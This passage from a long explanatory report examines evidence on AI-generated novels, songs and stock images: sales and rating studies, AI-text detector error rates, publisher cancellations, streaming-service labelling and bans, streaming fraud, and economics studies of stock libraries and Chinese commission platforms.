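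Kindle Unlimited may make dilution worse. Subscribers pay about $12 a month and can read any of several million books, so trying an unknown author costs them nothing extra. Books without AI text had a larger share of sales, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more of the books are on Kindle Unlimited. However, a subscription makes it easier for any new author to find readers, with or without AI, and the sales data don't separate borrowing from buying.

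The two research teams disagree about whether AI books have hurt human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI text drew about as many readers in 2025 as they had before ChatGPT. They have data from 2020 to 2022, which Chakrabarty and colleagues lack, but they rely on ratings rather than sales and cover every subject from cookery to law. Chakrabarty and colleagues have sales data for the kind of fiction where readers most easily swap one book for another. Both teams could be right if AI books have hurt self-published genre novelists and hardly anybody else. A study of genre fiction sales that began several years before ChatGPT would do much to settle the disagreement.

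When a group of authors sued Meta for training its AI on their books, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in 2025 that market dilution could decide such cases, but that the plaintiffs hadn't brought evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as such evidence. Publishers have an interest in the answer, and one supplied the sales data, though the researchers chose the books without knowing which contained AI text.

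### How far to trust the detector

Both studies rely on Pangram's AI-detection software. Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output* how self-publishers argued over a chart of AI books because it relied on this software. Pangram reports that its current version wrongly flags 0.04 percent of human texts and misses 0.14 percent of AI texts.

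If the detector checks a book in 200 passages and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of them, it will flag at least one passage in about 8 percent of novels written entirely by people. Chakrabarty and colleagues count a book as free of AI text only if the detector flags nothing, so some novels written only by people have probably ended up in the group with up to 25 percent AI text. Very few would reach the group above 25 percent through such errors.

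Missed AI text is probably the larger problem. Pangram measured its error rates on test texts, but people who sell AI novels have a reason to edit the text or fine-tune the model until the result sounds human. In the blind test of prose, passages from fine-tuned models nearly always got past a detector. If the best AI novels pass as human, AI's share of sales is larger than the researchers measured, and AI books sell better than the table shows.

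### Who gained

The most visible newcomers are authors who publish in bulk, and most of them gained little. In the eight subjects that Reimers and Waldfogel followed, the year's tenth most productive author used to publish about 20 books, but in 2025 the figure was more than 100. One newcomer had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total. Another released 172 titles in 2025 alone, none of which had a rating. Being able to produce so many books has brought such authors practically no audience.

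A few sellers did very well. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers spent $1.7 million within a year on eight books with substantial AI text published under one author name. The best-selling AI novel brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies, and each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000. These sums are before Amazon's cut, and one person may write under several names. The researchers kept the writers anonymous, so it is unclear from their data whether the top sellers were beginners or experienced novelists working faster.

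Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors for up to a year after their first book with substantial AI text, and only 385 released another. Most of those 385 published more than before, and the busiest quarter of them produced about 60 percent of the further AI books. Output was therefore concentrated, but less so than one would expect if a few content farms had produced everything.

Established authors are publishing more, and their best books still hold most of the top places. But if launch revenue per book has fallen, some of them may be writing more just to maintain their income. Readers got more choice and lower prices. In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel checked, AI books cost $7.93 on average and the others $16.53, though that gap partly reflects the kinds of book involved.

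Successful AI novels also share more rare phrases with other books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five words or more that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture" from one AI novel. These phrases covered 41.6 percent of the text in the 200 top-earning AI novels, 37.2 percent in the top-earning novels without AI text, and 19.1 percent in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove copying from any particular book. Human bestsellers are much closer to the AI novels than to the prize novels on this measure, which suggests that the phrases are largely a feature of popular genre fiction and that AI is good at producing what that market already buys.

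The lack of copyright in AI-written sentences doesn't seem to have hurt the top sellers, perhaps because a rival who wanted to reprint those sentences would first have to work out which ones AI wrote.

### Whether readers accepted AI books or didn't know

Authors must tell Amazon about text, images or translations that an AI tool created, even if they edited them heavily afterwards. They don't have to disclose AI that only assisted them. Amazon doesn't tell customers which books authors have disclosed as containing AI-generated material. It also limits how many books a person can upload in a day, whether or not they used AI.

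High sales of AI novels can't show that readers accept AI fiction, because readers who would refuse it may have bought some by mistake. Some readers try to avoid it, and users of the book site Goodreads compile public lists of titles they believe are "AI slop". The creator of one list wrote that sellers hide their use of AI because otherwise nobody would buy the books. Chakrabarty and colleagues think secrecy may give AI books an advantage, but say they have no data to test this.

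AI books sell less and get lower ratings even though Amazon doesn't label them for buyers, so a label can't be the cause. Some buyers may recognise AI prose in the free sample, while others may find the book dull or never come across it. General readers slightly preferred AI prose in blind tests, but they saw only short passages.

Some sellers deliberately don't disclose that they use AI. A romance writer publishing as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per title. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, she has since told the Guardian that she has written 370 novels with AI and advises other authors not to disclose their use of it.

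Hachette, one of the largest publishers, dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* amid suspicion that AI had written much of it. Mia Ballard published the book herself in February 2025, and it did well enough for Hachette to bring it out in Britain that November and plan an American edition for spring 2026. Readers had complained for months about its prose and lack of depth, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). In March 2026, the New York Times approached Hachette with what it called evidence that AI had written much of the book, and Hachette cancelled the American edition. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports Hachette's statement that it made the decision before the newspaper's article came out. Hachette also stopped selling the British edition, which had sold 1,800 printed copies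 by then, according to Futurism.

Ballard denies using AI and blames an editor for the disputed passages. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the Times. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reports that Pangram's founder ran the text through his software, which estimated that AI had generated 78 percent of it. That is strong evidence that the book contained a lot of AI text, but detection software can't identify who added it.

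If the detector is right, the book partly supports the claim that generative AI democratises art. An author without a publisher released a novel, found readers, and won a contract from editors who seem not to have noticed anything wrong. She lost the contract when people came to believe that AI had written the novel. Hachette's editors had judged the same text good enough to sell, so the cancellation looks more like the way Goodreads readers avoid AI books than a judgement of the novel itself. Publishers also have a practical reason to be cautious, because they buy exclusive rights and AI text may not carry any.

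The German publisher Rowohlt made a similar decision in November 2026, cancelling its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use. Writers who say they used no AI have also come under suspicion. The same month Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, denied having written it with AI. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says she has the drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it.

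## Songs on streaming services

Unlike Amazon with its e-books, several music streaming services now detect AI songs, label them and keep them out of the playlists they assemble for listeners, and one is about to delete them. Their figures are more direct evidence of what people listen to than counts of ratings are of what people read. But the services' rules affect those figures, because few people hear a song that a service won't recommend. Music also differs from books in that many people who generate songs never meant strangers to hear them.

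### Making songs and keeping them

The song generator Suno had 2 million paying subscribers by February 2026 and revenue running at $300 million a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said that more than 100 million people had used it in the two years since its launch. About one in fifty of them was paying, at an average of about $150 a year. Most subscribers make songs as a hobby, and many don't stay long. Radio X describes an investor presentation that put the share remaining after 30 days at about 25 percent.

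*AI music is 'come for the gimmick, stay for the joy'* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Shulman, reports that people who create content for a living make up a mid-single-digit percentage of Suno's users, and that the great majority love music but had never made any. It also reports that nearly everyone in the music industry now uses Suno for ideas and drafts, though few admit it in public. Both claims can be true because there are far fewer professional musicians than people who like songs.

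Some users do more than type one line. They try to steer the software with "metatags", short and sometimes peculiar instructions mixed in with the lyrics. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, their study of a large collection of songs made with Suno and Udio between May and October 2024. They also sorted the prompts, tags and lyrics by theme and language.

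Much of the evidence on whether people publish these songs comes from companies with a commercial interest. USV, a venture capital firm, agrees with Shulman that people on Suno make music for the joy of it, whereas people on YouTube or TikTok hope for an audience or an income. But Suno also publishes advice urging users to post their tracks to its own community, where others can remix them, so it evidently wants more users to share.

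Neume's *Analysis of 123,000 AI-generated songs reveals a creation-consumption paradox* (2026) covers the songs that 32,000 users of Neume, another AI music company, made over 13 months, a little under four each. Nearly half had never been played, and 97 percent had fewer than 50 plays. Neume concludes that people make songs as a personal and disposable act and don't mind that nobody listens. The play counts fit that reading, but a song that even its maker hasn't played isn't a keepsake, and many of the unplayed songs are probably failed attempts.

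A rough calculation also suggests that most AI-generated songs never reach a streaming service. If each of Suno's paying subscribers made one song a week, they would make about 286,000 songs a day. The French streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day from all generators together. One song a week is a guess, but a low one for people who pay for the software.

Some people now listen mainly to songs they generated themselves. techyes' *Nobody wants to tell me why* reports that the bassist and YouTuber Adam Neely attributes this largely to narcissism. The column suggests laziness is a better explanation, because typing a prompt is quicker than learning the bass or searching for music one likes. Both explanations are rather harsh. People who eat their own cooking, to use Shulman's comparison, aren't called narcissists. But people who listen to their own generated songs may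 spend less time on other musicians' work, and streaming services' figures for AI music wouldn't show this loss.

### Two projects that found listeners

Telisha Jones, from Mississippi, writes lyrics and uses the AI software Suno to generate the singing, playing and production. She releases the songs as Xania Monet, a fictional singer. Xania Monet has had gospel and R&B singles in the charts, according to the German broadcaster DW, and in 2025 Jones signed a record deal with Hallwood Media.

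Jones is therefore stronger evidence that generative AI democratises art than someone who types a single line, and she has a better claim to own her work. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning, she is the author of her lyrics but probably not of the generated voice and accompaniment. But, like Jason Allen, she is known because she succeeded, and nobody has counted the lyricists who used AI in the same way and found no listeners.

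Chart positions can also overstate the size of an audience. DW reports that "Walk My Walk", by an entirely AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on a chart of country song downloads in November 2025. Few people buy downloads now that most stream music, so a fairly small number of buyers can put a song at the top of such a chart.

In June 2025 a band called The Velvet Sundown released two albums' worth of psychedelic rock, with pictures of four shaggy-haired men and no disclosure that it was AI. Spotify's software put the songs in Discover Weekly, the playlist it assembles for each user, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). The band soon had more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. In July a man who claimed to have created it told Rolling Stone that it was wholly AI-generated, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025).

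The people behind the band later called it a synthetic project under human creative direction and said they had meant it as an artistic experiment. Many early fans felt misled, according to TechRepublic's *The Rising Challenge of Spotting AI-Generated Music*. A year later, the band released a version of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You".

Spotify's figure of 850,000 listeners counts everyone who played a song by the artist in the past 28 days, so somebody who has Discover Weekly on while washing up counts as much as a fan. The case shows that listeners will leave a generated rock song playing when they have no reason to suspect that it is generated. It also shows how much such a band depends on recommendations, because hardly anybody would have searched for a band with no history and no concerts.

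### Half the uploads and a sliver of the listening

Deezer, which has run its own detector since January 2025, has published the most detailed figures. The table compares its November 2025 figures (Deezer, 2025) with those in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (Deezer, 2026). The last row multiplies the share of streams by the fraction that wasn't fraudulent.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
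|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks a day | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of all new tracks | 34% | over 50% on peak days |
| Share of all streams | about 0.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Fraudulent part of those streams | up to 70% | up to 85% (2025 figure) |
| Genuine AI streams as a share of all streams | about 0.15% | 0.15% to 0.45% |

If the 85 percent fraud rate still holds, real people's plays of AI tracks make up between one stream in 670 and one in 220. Deezer says "up to" 85 percent, so the last row is a minimum. At a fraud rate of 70 percent, genuine listening in June would be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent of streams. Uploads rose by 80 percent between the two reports, while genuine listening may have stayed flat or tripled. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told The Verge in *AI music is flooding streaming services but who wants it* that listening "is not gaining much traction"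 once Deezer removes the fraud, and is concentrated on a few viral tracks.

Streaming fraud means playing one's own tracks with automated accounts to collect royalties. Many services pool subscribers' money and divide it by share of streams, so fake plays take money from everyone else. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 99 million real streams, and a fraudster adds a million fake ones. Each stream then earns one cent, and the fraudster collects $10,000. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so the fraudster spreads them over 10,000 songs with 100 plays each. Getting that many recordings used to be the difficult part, but a music generator makes it easy.

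Deezer says streaming fraud is the main reason people upload AI tracks. In 2025, 8 percent of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent, about a tenth of the rate for AI tracks. But most of the fraud uses other music, or AI music that the detector misses. If AI tracks drew 0.5 percent of streams in 2025 and 85 percent of those were fake, they accounted for about a twentieth of all fake streams on Deezer. At 3 percent of streams, they would account for about a third.

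AI tracks' small share of listening is a poor measure of taste. Deezer keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why people stream them so little. A listener has to search for an AI song, follow a link or import it from another service. On Spotify, the Velvet Sundown gained its audience through the kind of promotion that Deezer withholds from AI tracks.

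AI tracks make up half of uploads but less than half a percent of streams. These figures also cover different music, since uploads are new tracks and streams come from the whole catalogue. Most listening goes to music that people already know, some of it decades old, and a new song by an unknown human also gets very few streams. A fairer comparison would use the AI share of the whole catalogue. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the streaming service Tidal tags about 27 million tracks, or 6.3 percent of its catalogue, as fully AI-generated. If Deezer's catalogue has a similar share, the average AI track gets between 2 and 7 percent as many genuine plays as the average track. That is still very low, but comparing uploads with streams makes the gap look several times wider.

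Tidal reports that 96 percent of its AI tracks had no plays in three months. Houghton misstates this as 96 percent of listeners ignoring AI music. The other 4 percent, about a million AI tracks, were played at least once. Tidal gave no matching figure for human tracks, many of which also go unheard. No service seems to have published the most useful comparison, between AI songs and songs by unknown human musicians from the same month with the same chance of being recommended.

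Deezer also has a commercial interest in these figures, because its detector is worth more when there is more AI music. It has sold the detector to other companies since January 2026, and the chart publisher Billboard uses it. Tidal's numbers are a useful check because they come from a different detector, made by the French company Ircam Amplify. Tidal found that 43 percent of the tracks it received over 90 days were fully AI-generated, and on 6 November 2026 the share passed 60 percent. Ircam Amplify sells its software too, but two detectors that roughly agree are better evidence than one. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) links to a comparison in which Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify report listening figures largely similar to Deezer's.

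### What listeners say and what they have saved

Deezer has twice paid the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes the second survey, in which 41 percent of people who stream music said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45 percent a year earlier. In the first survey, 40 percent said they would skip such music without listening to it.

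These answers are the clearest sign that people avoid AI music, rather than just rating it lower as listeners did in label experiments. But people can easily tell a pollster they would use a filter without ever using one. Many are also curious, and 61 percent said they would listen to AI music at least once, down from 66 percent. Opinions also varied by use. Fifty-four percent found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to make a full track with AI and little human involvement, while 45 percent found it acceptable for the artist to produce, mix or master with AI.

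The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 percent, compared with 61 percent in Brazil. NPR's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the research company Luminate also found people becoming less comfortable with AI music. People in Luminate's surveys were least comfortable with new music that imitates the sound or style of existing artists.

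Many listeners seem unaware that their playlists contain AI-generated music. In the 2026 survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services that October and found at least one such track in nearly 57 percent. If the two groups were alike, at least about 31 percent of people would have AI tracks while believing they had none, because the two shares add up to about 131 percent.

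The groups may not be alike, because Deezer surveyed the general public in eight countries but checked the libraries of people who had just chosen a service known for labelling AI music. A library of hundreds of songs can also easily include one AI track, especially when some of the songs came from playlists that other people made. Still, people generally save songs they don't mind hearing again, so a saved track is better evidence than a rating that listeners accept AI songs when nobody identifies them. It can't show how many would delete the track once they knew.

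Deezer's best-known finding is that 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. In the 2025 survey, each participant heard three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* reports that the survey counted anyone who got even one track wrong as unable to tell.

Only 3 percent of the listeners judged all three tracks correctly. The test was strict, but that doesn't explain the result, because someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass 12.5 percent of the time. Something about the tracks must have misled the listeners. When O'Brien played the same three to ten people, several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trick and marked it as human. Only one of the ten got all three right, and together they judged 43 percent of the tracks correctly.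 The test therefore partly measured second-guessing, and its results depended on three particular songs.

A more careful experiment found that people do little better than chance at telling AI songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) gave listeners pairs of songs, one by a human and one by AI, and asked which was which. They took the AI songs from a Reddit forum where people post songs they made with Suno, so they hadn't picked the examples themselves. Listeners chose correctly 53 percent of the time, according to Scientific American. They did better when the two songs were similar in style, probably because similar songs are easier to compare, and they relied mostly on the voices and technical flaws.

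Neither test asked people which song they would rather hear, so the results don't show that listeners like AI music as much as human-made music. Together with the libraries, though, the tests make it unlikely that most listeners avoid AI songs by ear. Anyone who wants to avoid them depends on the service to label them.

### What the services do about it

The services differ in what they count as AI music and in how they find it.

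| Service | What the rule covers | How the service finds it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Artists who present a realistic AI-made person as themselves | Artists declare it, or Spotify's reviewers decide | A badge, and no recommendations unless the listener shows an interest |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Its own detector | A label and no recommendations. Deezer deletes tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
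| Tidal, from 9 December 2026 | Fully AI-generated recordings | Distributors' declarations and Ircam Amplify's detector | Deletion, and rejection of new ones |
| Bandcamp | Music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI | Users report it | A ban |
| Apple Music | AI use that distributors declare | Distributors' declarations | A label |

Spotify announced its "AI Persona" badge on 11 August 2026, explaining that listeners dislike finding out that an artist who seems human is an AI creation. Badges began to appear in mid-September. The badge reads "AI Persona" when artists have declared it themselves and "Likely AI Persona" when Spotify's reviewers have decided. The reviewers are starting with artists who have a sizeable audience, and artists can appeal. Spotify keeps badged artists' music out of its editors' playlists and automatic recommendations, except for listeners who, for example,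 follow the artist.

The badge depends on how an artist is presented, regardless of how the music was made. The music distributor iMusician points out that a person can generate an entire track without receiving the badge, provided the profile doesn't present an invented human. This affects newcomers unevenly. If Spotify's reviewers judge Xania Monet's pictures to be realistic, Jones loses recommendations even though she writes her own lyrics. Someone who types a one-line prompt and uses a picture of a sunset as cover art doesn't get the badge.

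Spotify removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the year to September 2025, according to Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music*. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that it also kept 50 million tracks out of its recommendations in 2026, using signs such as how often people skip them. Both totals cover spam of every kind, so they aren't counts of AI music. Spotify still pays normal royalties when real people play AI songs.

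Tidal tried a milder rule before its ban. On 29 June 2026 it said it would accept and label AI music but pay no royalties on wholly AI-generated tracks (Music Business Worldwide, *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*). It told 404 Media that this meant songs in which generative AI had made every component (*Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*). Those royalties stopped on 15 July, but AI tracks were still 43 percent of deliveries that autumn, which is hard to explain if uploaders wanted Tidal's money. The most likely reason is that distributors send each track to many services at once, so a rule at one small service hardly affects what people upload.

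In November Tidal announced that it would delete about 29 million fully AI-generated tracks and turn away 80,000 to 85,000 a day. *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) notes that Tidal has tagged only 27 million so far and that none of the reports explains the difference. Tidal may expect to find the other two million before it finishes early in 2027. Songs that people made with AI's help can stay.

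Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January 2026, before Tidal, which is often called the first major service to do so. Bandcamp's rule is also broader than Tidal's, because it covers music made "in substantial part" by AI and forbids using AI to imitate another artist or style, according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious music, according to *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, so it depends on listeners, who could barely tell AI music from human music in the blind tests. The small high-quality service Qobuz also prohibits fully AI-generated content, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026).

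Apple Music takes the lightest approach, relying on distributors to declare AI use. Gadget Hacks, citing Engadget, reports that this system has "no apparent enforcement mechanism". Boles writes that Apple is now moving to a visible "Made With AI" label, which uploaders can avoid by not declaring AI use.

These differences matter most to people like Jones, who bring one skill and generate the rest. A detector analyses sound, so it can't identify who wrote the words. Tidal says it will act only against wholly AI-generated recordings, not compositions, so it is unclear whether it would act against a Suno recording of human-written lyrics. Bandcamp's rule would probably exclude such a song, while Apple Music would only label it.

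### Who decides what listeners hear

Ben Geudens, who writes about AI and has played in several bands, argues in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* (2026) that streaming services have gone beyond informing listeners and now decide who gets an audience. He says that if people dislike finding out that a singer isn't real, labelling the song as AI-generated solves the problem. Services already track which songs people skip, save and replay, so they can demote what nobody wants regardless of how it was made. He adds that conventional recording forces songwriters to bargain with guitarists, drummers, producers and managers, and that AI generators remove many of those vetoes, while the recommendation ban introduces a new one.

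Much of this is right, because unknown musicians find listeners largely through recommendations. Deezer's rules even conflict, since it withholds AI tracks from recommendations and then deletes those that nobody has streamed for six months. Deezer could delete a song that a grandmother plays once a year on a birthday, even though the song can be worth keeping without being recommended to anyone.

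Fraud is a weaker reason to bar every AI track than the streaming services suggest. Deezer already finds fraudulent streams and removes them from the royalty pool, and it says the remaining effect on human artists' earnings is small. It could keep doing that without changing how it recommends music by anyone who doesn't cheat. But Deezer can remove only the fraud it detects, and tracks that are cheap to make let a fraudster hide fake plays among more songs. A high fraud rate is therefore a fair reason to look harder at AI uploads.

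The volume of uploads is a stronger argument. A service can learn from skips and saves only after it has played a song to somebody. If it needs 100 trial plays to judge a track, then at 90,000 tracks a day Deezer would have to fit 9 million trial plays a day into people's listening. Those plays would mostly be of songs people would skip, and they would take up the same slots that introduce unknown human musicians. Geudens might suggest limiting how many tracks one person can upload, as Amazon does with books. That would restrict bulk uploaders without penalising someone with one good song, though people could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

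Trust is the hardest argument to weigh because listeners disagree. In Deezer's survey, 72 percent wanted to know when a service recommends AI music, which supports labelling it. Only 41 percent wanted to filter it out, which supports giving people a choice more than barring the music for everyone. Geudens also observes that if people need a label before they dislike a song, the label isn't a measure of its quality. But listeners may reasonably care about things they can't hear, such as whether a real person is behind the song or whether the software company paid the musicians whose recordings it used.

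False alarms affect musicians who used no AI. Ircam Amplify puts its false alarm rate below 0.02 percent. Tidal's figures imply that it receives about 110,000 human tracks a day, so at that rate it could wrongly reject up to 22 of them. The purge of the existing catalogue is a bigger risk, because a scan of Tidal's roughly 400 million tracks without an AI tag would wrongly flag up to 80,000 at the same rate. The true number may be far smaller, since 0.02 percent is the seller's upper limit, but Boles found no report of an appeals process at Tidal. Spotify has one, and *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reports that listeners will also be able to flag artists they suspect, which may lead more human musicians to appeal.

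Streaming services still support some kinds of AI music. Houghton notes that Spotify has made deals that will let subscribers remix songs with AI. The remixes use music whose owners have agreed to take part, and they keep listeners on Spotify. Spotify may therefore give a subscriber a tool for remixing a famous song but refuse to recommend a song she generated and released under an invented persona. This arrangement protects artists better than unlicensed training does, but it lets the service and the record companies decide which kinds of AI music can reach an audience.

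Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from search results, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The number of people who turn it on will be a more direct test of whether the 41 percent meant what they told pollsters. Deezer will have no matching switch for listeners who want it to recommend AI songs.

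## Stock images and commissioned illustration

People who buy pictures search for them and choose them themselves, unlike people who stream music, who mostly hear what a service plays them. A blogger who needs a picture of an angry driver can license a ready-made one from a stock library's website. Someone who has invented a character can commission an artist to draw it. Generative AI can produce either kind of picture, but the two groups of buyers have treated it very differently.

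### A stock library that let AI in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock libraries, which holds nearly half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, all at the same price. An image's maker gets a third of that price, or about $1 for each image used under a $30 plan for ten images.

In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers must label AI images, and those who lie can lose their accounts. Buyers can see the label and filter AI images out. The library doesn't accept AI images that show real brands, mainly because of copyright worries, and this exception gave the economists a comparison group. They sorted 3.3 million images by about 62,000 sellers into 1,841 narrow markets, each defined by a search term such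 as "road rage" or "tennis ball". In 395 of these markets the search term was a brand such as Starbucks, so the library didn't accept AI images there.

The economists then compared changes in the open markets with changes in the branded markets over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. If uploads doubled in the open markets and grew by a tenth in the branded ones, they would attribute to AI only the growth beyond that tenth. Anything that affects the whole library, such as a busy season, should affect both groups and so cancel out.

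The method assumes that without AI the two groups of markets would have kept moving together, as they had before. But the groups are not very alike. About 82 percent of new images sold in the branded markets, compared with 24 percent in the open ones. Sellers who gave up on one kind of picture may also have switched to the other, which would exaggerate the effect. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to the branded markets whose pictures least resembled those in the open markets.

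The table shows their estimates alongside newer ones from the abstract of Goldberg's May 2026 talk, published on the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* page (2026).

| Change in the open markets caused by AI | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Sellers working without AI | −22% | −29% |
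| New images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives lower figures for new images (78 percent) and sales (39 percent), which Waikar (2025) repeats in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Those figures are changes in logarithms that the introduction reports as percentages. The economists estimated a change of 0.786 in the logarithm of the number of images, which is a rise of 119 percent (*e*^0.786 = 2.19). The table shows the converted figures.

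In both versions, buyers bought many AI images and fewer non-AI images. In the 2025 paper, sales grew less than the number of sellers, so the average seller sold fewer images, but in the 2026 abstract, sales grew more than the number of sellers. In both, uploads grew faster than sales, so a new image was less likely to sell.

Some sellers left before they had any AI images to compete with. In the six months between the announcement and the new policy, the number of sellers working without AI fell by about 16 percent. Some may have objected to the policy, and others may have expected to lose to AI competitors. "How can we compete?" one wrote on a sellers' forum. Goldberg and Lam infer from the rising quality of the remaining pictures that the weaker sellers left.

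"Quality" here means how likely an image would have been to sell before AI arrived, as predicted by a program trained on earlier sales. An image therefore scores well if it resembles what buyers already liked. The 2025 paper reports a rise in quality of about 1 percent for new images, and the 2026 abstract reports a rise of 10 percent overall and 2 percent for images made without AI.

They have become less positive about the variety of AI images. In 2025 they found that AI images differed somewhat from what each market had offered before and slightly widened the range, and Goldberg told Waikar that the images were "not just copies of one another". In the 2026 abstract, they say that AI images cluster heavily, which may limit their value, and that sellers working without AI have moved into niches.

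### Why stock buyers accepted AI images

In label experiments, people said that a picture was worth much less if AI had made it. Stock image buyers could see a similar label and filter out AI images, and they paid the same for either kind, but they still bought AI images. The difference is probably due to what they wanted the pictures for. Goldberg describes them as writers illustrating an article or businesses that need an image for a pamphlet. They also prefer images that nobody has used yet, because these help a page rank higher in search results, and AI supplies them cheaply.

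AI also filled gaps in the supply of images. In markets with fewer than about 374 images before the change, new uploads rose by about 163 percent, compared with about 85 percent in larger markets. Sales also grew more in the small markets, and sellers working without AI lost less there. Some buyers in these markets had evidently lacked a suitable picture, which supports the argument that cheaper production can serve people who were underserved in the old market.

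However, the person who picks the image is seldom the person who looks at it. Readers of the pamphlet may never learn that AI made the picture, so these sales show that businesses accept AI images but are weak evidence of whether the public does. Also, because the price is fixed, buyers who valued AI images a little less couldn't pay less for them, and the only sign would be fewer sales.

The library's data can't show how many of the AI sellers were beginners. Most sellers are individuals or very small firms, and the data doesn't distinguish an experienced photographer who opens an account to sell AI images from a beginner. But the new business spread across many sellers. Sales in the open markets as a whole became no more concentrated among a few sellers, while sales of images made without AI became clearly more concentrated.

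Selling AI stock images still takes work, though little of it is drawing. Sellers on the forums advise each other to check images for flaws at up to 300 percent zoom and to choose titles and keywords carefully, because buyers use these to find images.

Stock image sellers earn little. Before AI, an average unbranded market had about ten active sellers a month, who together added 37 images, of which eight sold. If each sold once at $1, the ten sellers shared $8 a month, although most sellers offer pictures in many markets. A newcomer can earn a little as long as buyers would rather pay for a vetted and licensed image than generate one themselves. Copyright matters less to stock buyers than to a publisher, because they don't expect exclusive use of the picture.

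### Commissions when the first tools arrived

People who had an idea but couldn't draw it could always pay someone else to. On Mihuashi, a large Chinese commission platform, customers post a description and a budget, artists apply, and the customer picks one. In October 2022 hackers leaked an image generator that the American company NovelAI had trained to draw in the style of Japanese animation. Anyone could then run it for free, including people in China, where foreign image generators had been hard to use.

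Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treated the leak as a natural experiment, an accident that affects one group but not another. They compared orders for full-length anime characters, which the leaked model drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it would draw badly. They report that prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and total spending rose by 56 percent. These figures are also logarithms treated as percentages. Converted to actual percentages, they mean that prices fell by 47 percent, orders more than tripled and total spending rose by 76 percent.

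The researchers conclude that everyone gained, but this is doubtful for the artists. They received about half as much per picture, so they earned about half as much per hour unless they spent less time on each one. The researchers didn't observe whether the artists used AI. If many of them did, or if the new orders were for simpler pictures, the extra orders may have been worth taking.

Most of the growth came from personal orders, which are pictures for the customer's private use. The researchers estimate that the leak brought about 130 extra personal orders a week and 37 extra commercial ones, though commercial orders cost more and made up about a third of the extra spending. Personal orders rose about nineteenfold from a low base. Their prices fell by more than 60 percent, while commercial prices fell by only about 9 percent. Many of the new customers would probably never have paid the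 old price, much like the readers and listeners whom cheaper production is supposed to reach.

Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the completed orders after it. This is weaker evidence about newcomers than it looks, because the data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, and the researchers don't say what share new artists normally win in their first few months. They also compared only two categories of picture, so anything else that made anime characters more popular that winter would count as an effect of AI.

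### The same launch, seen from a sharing site

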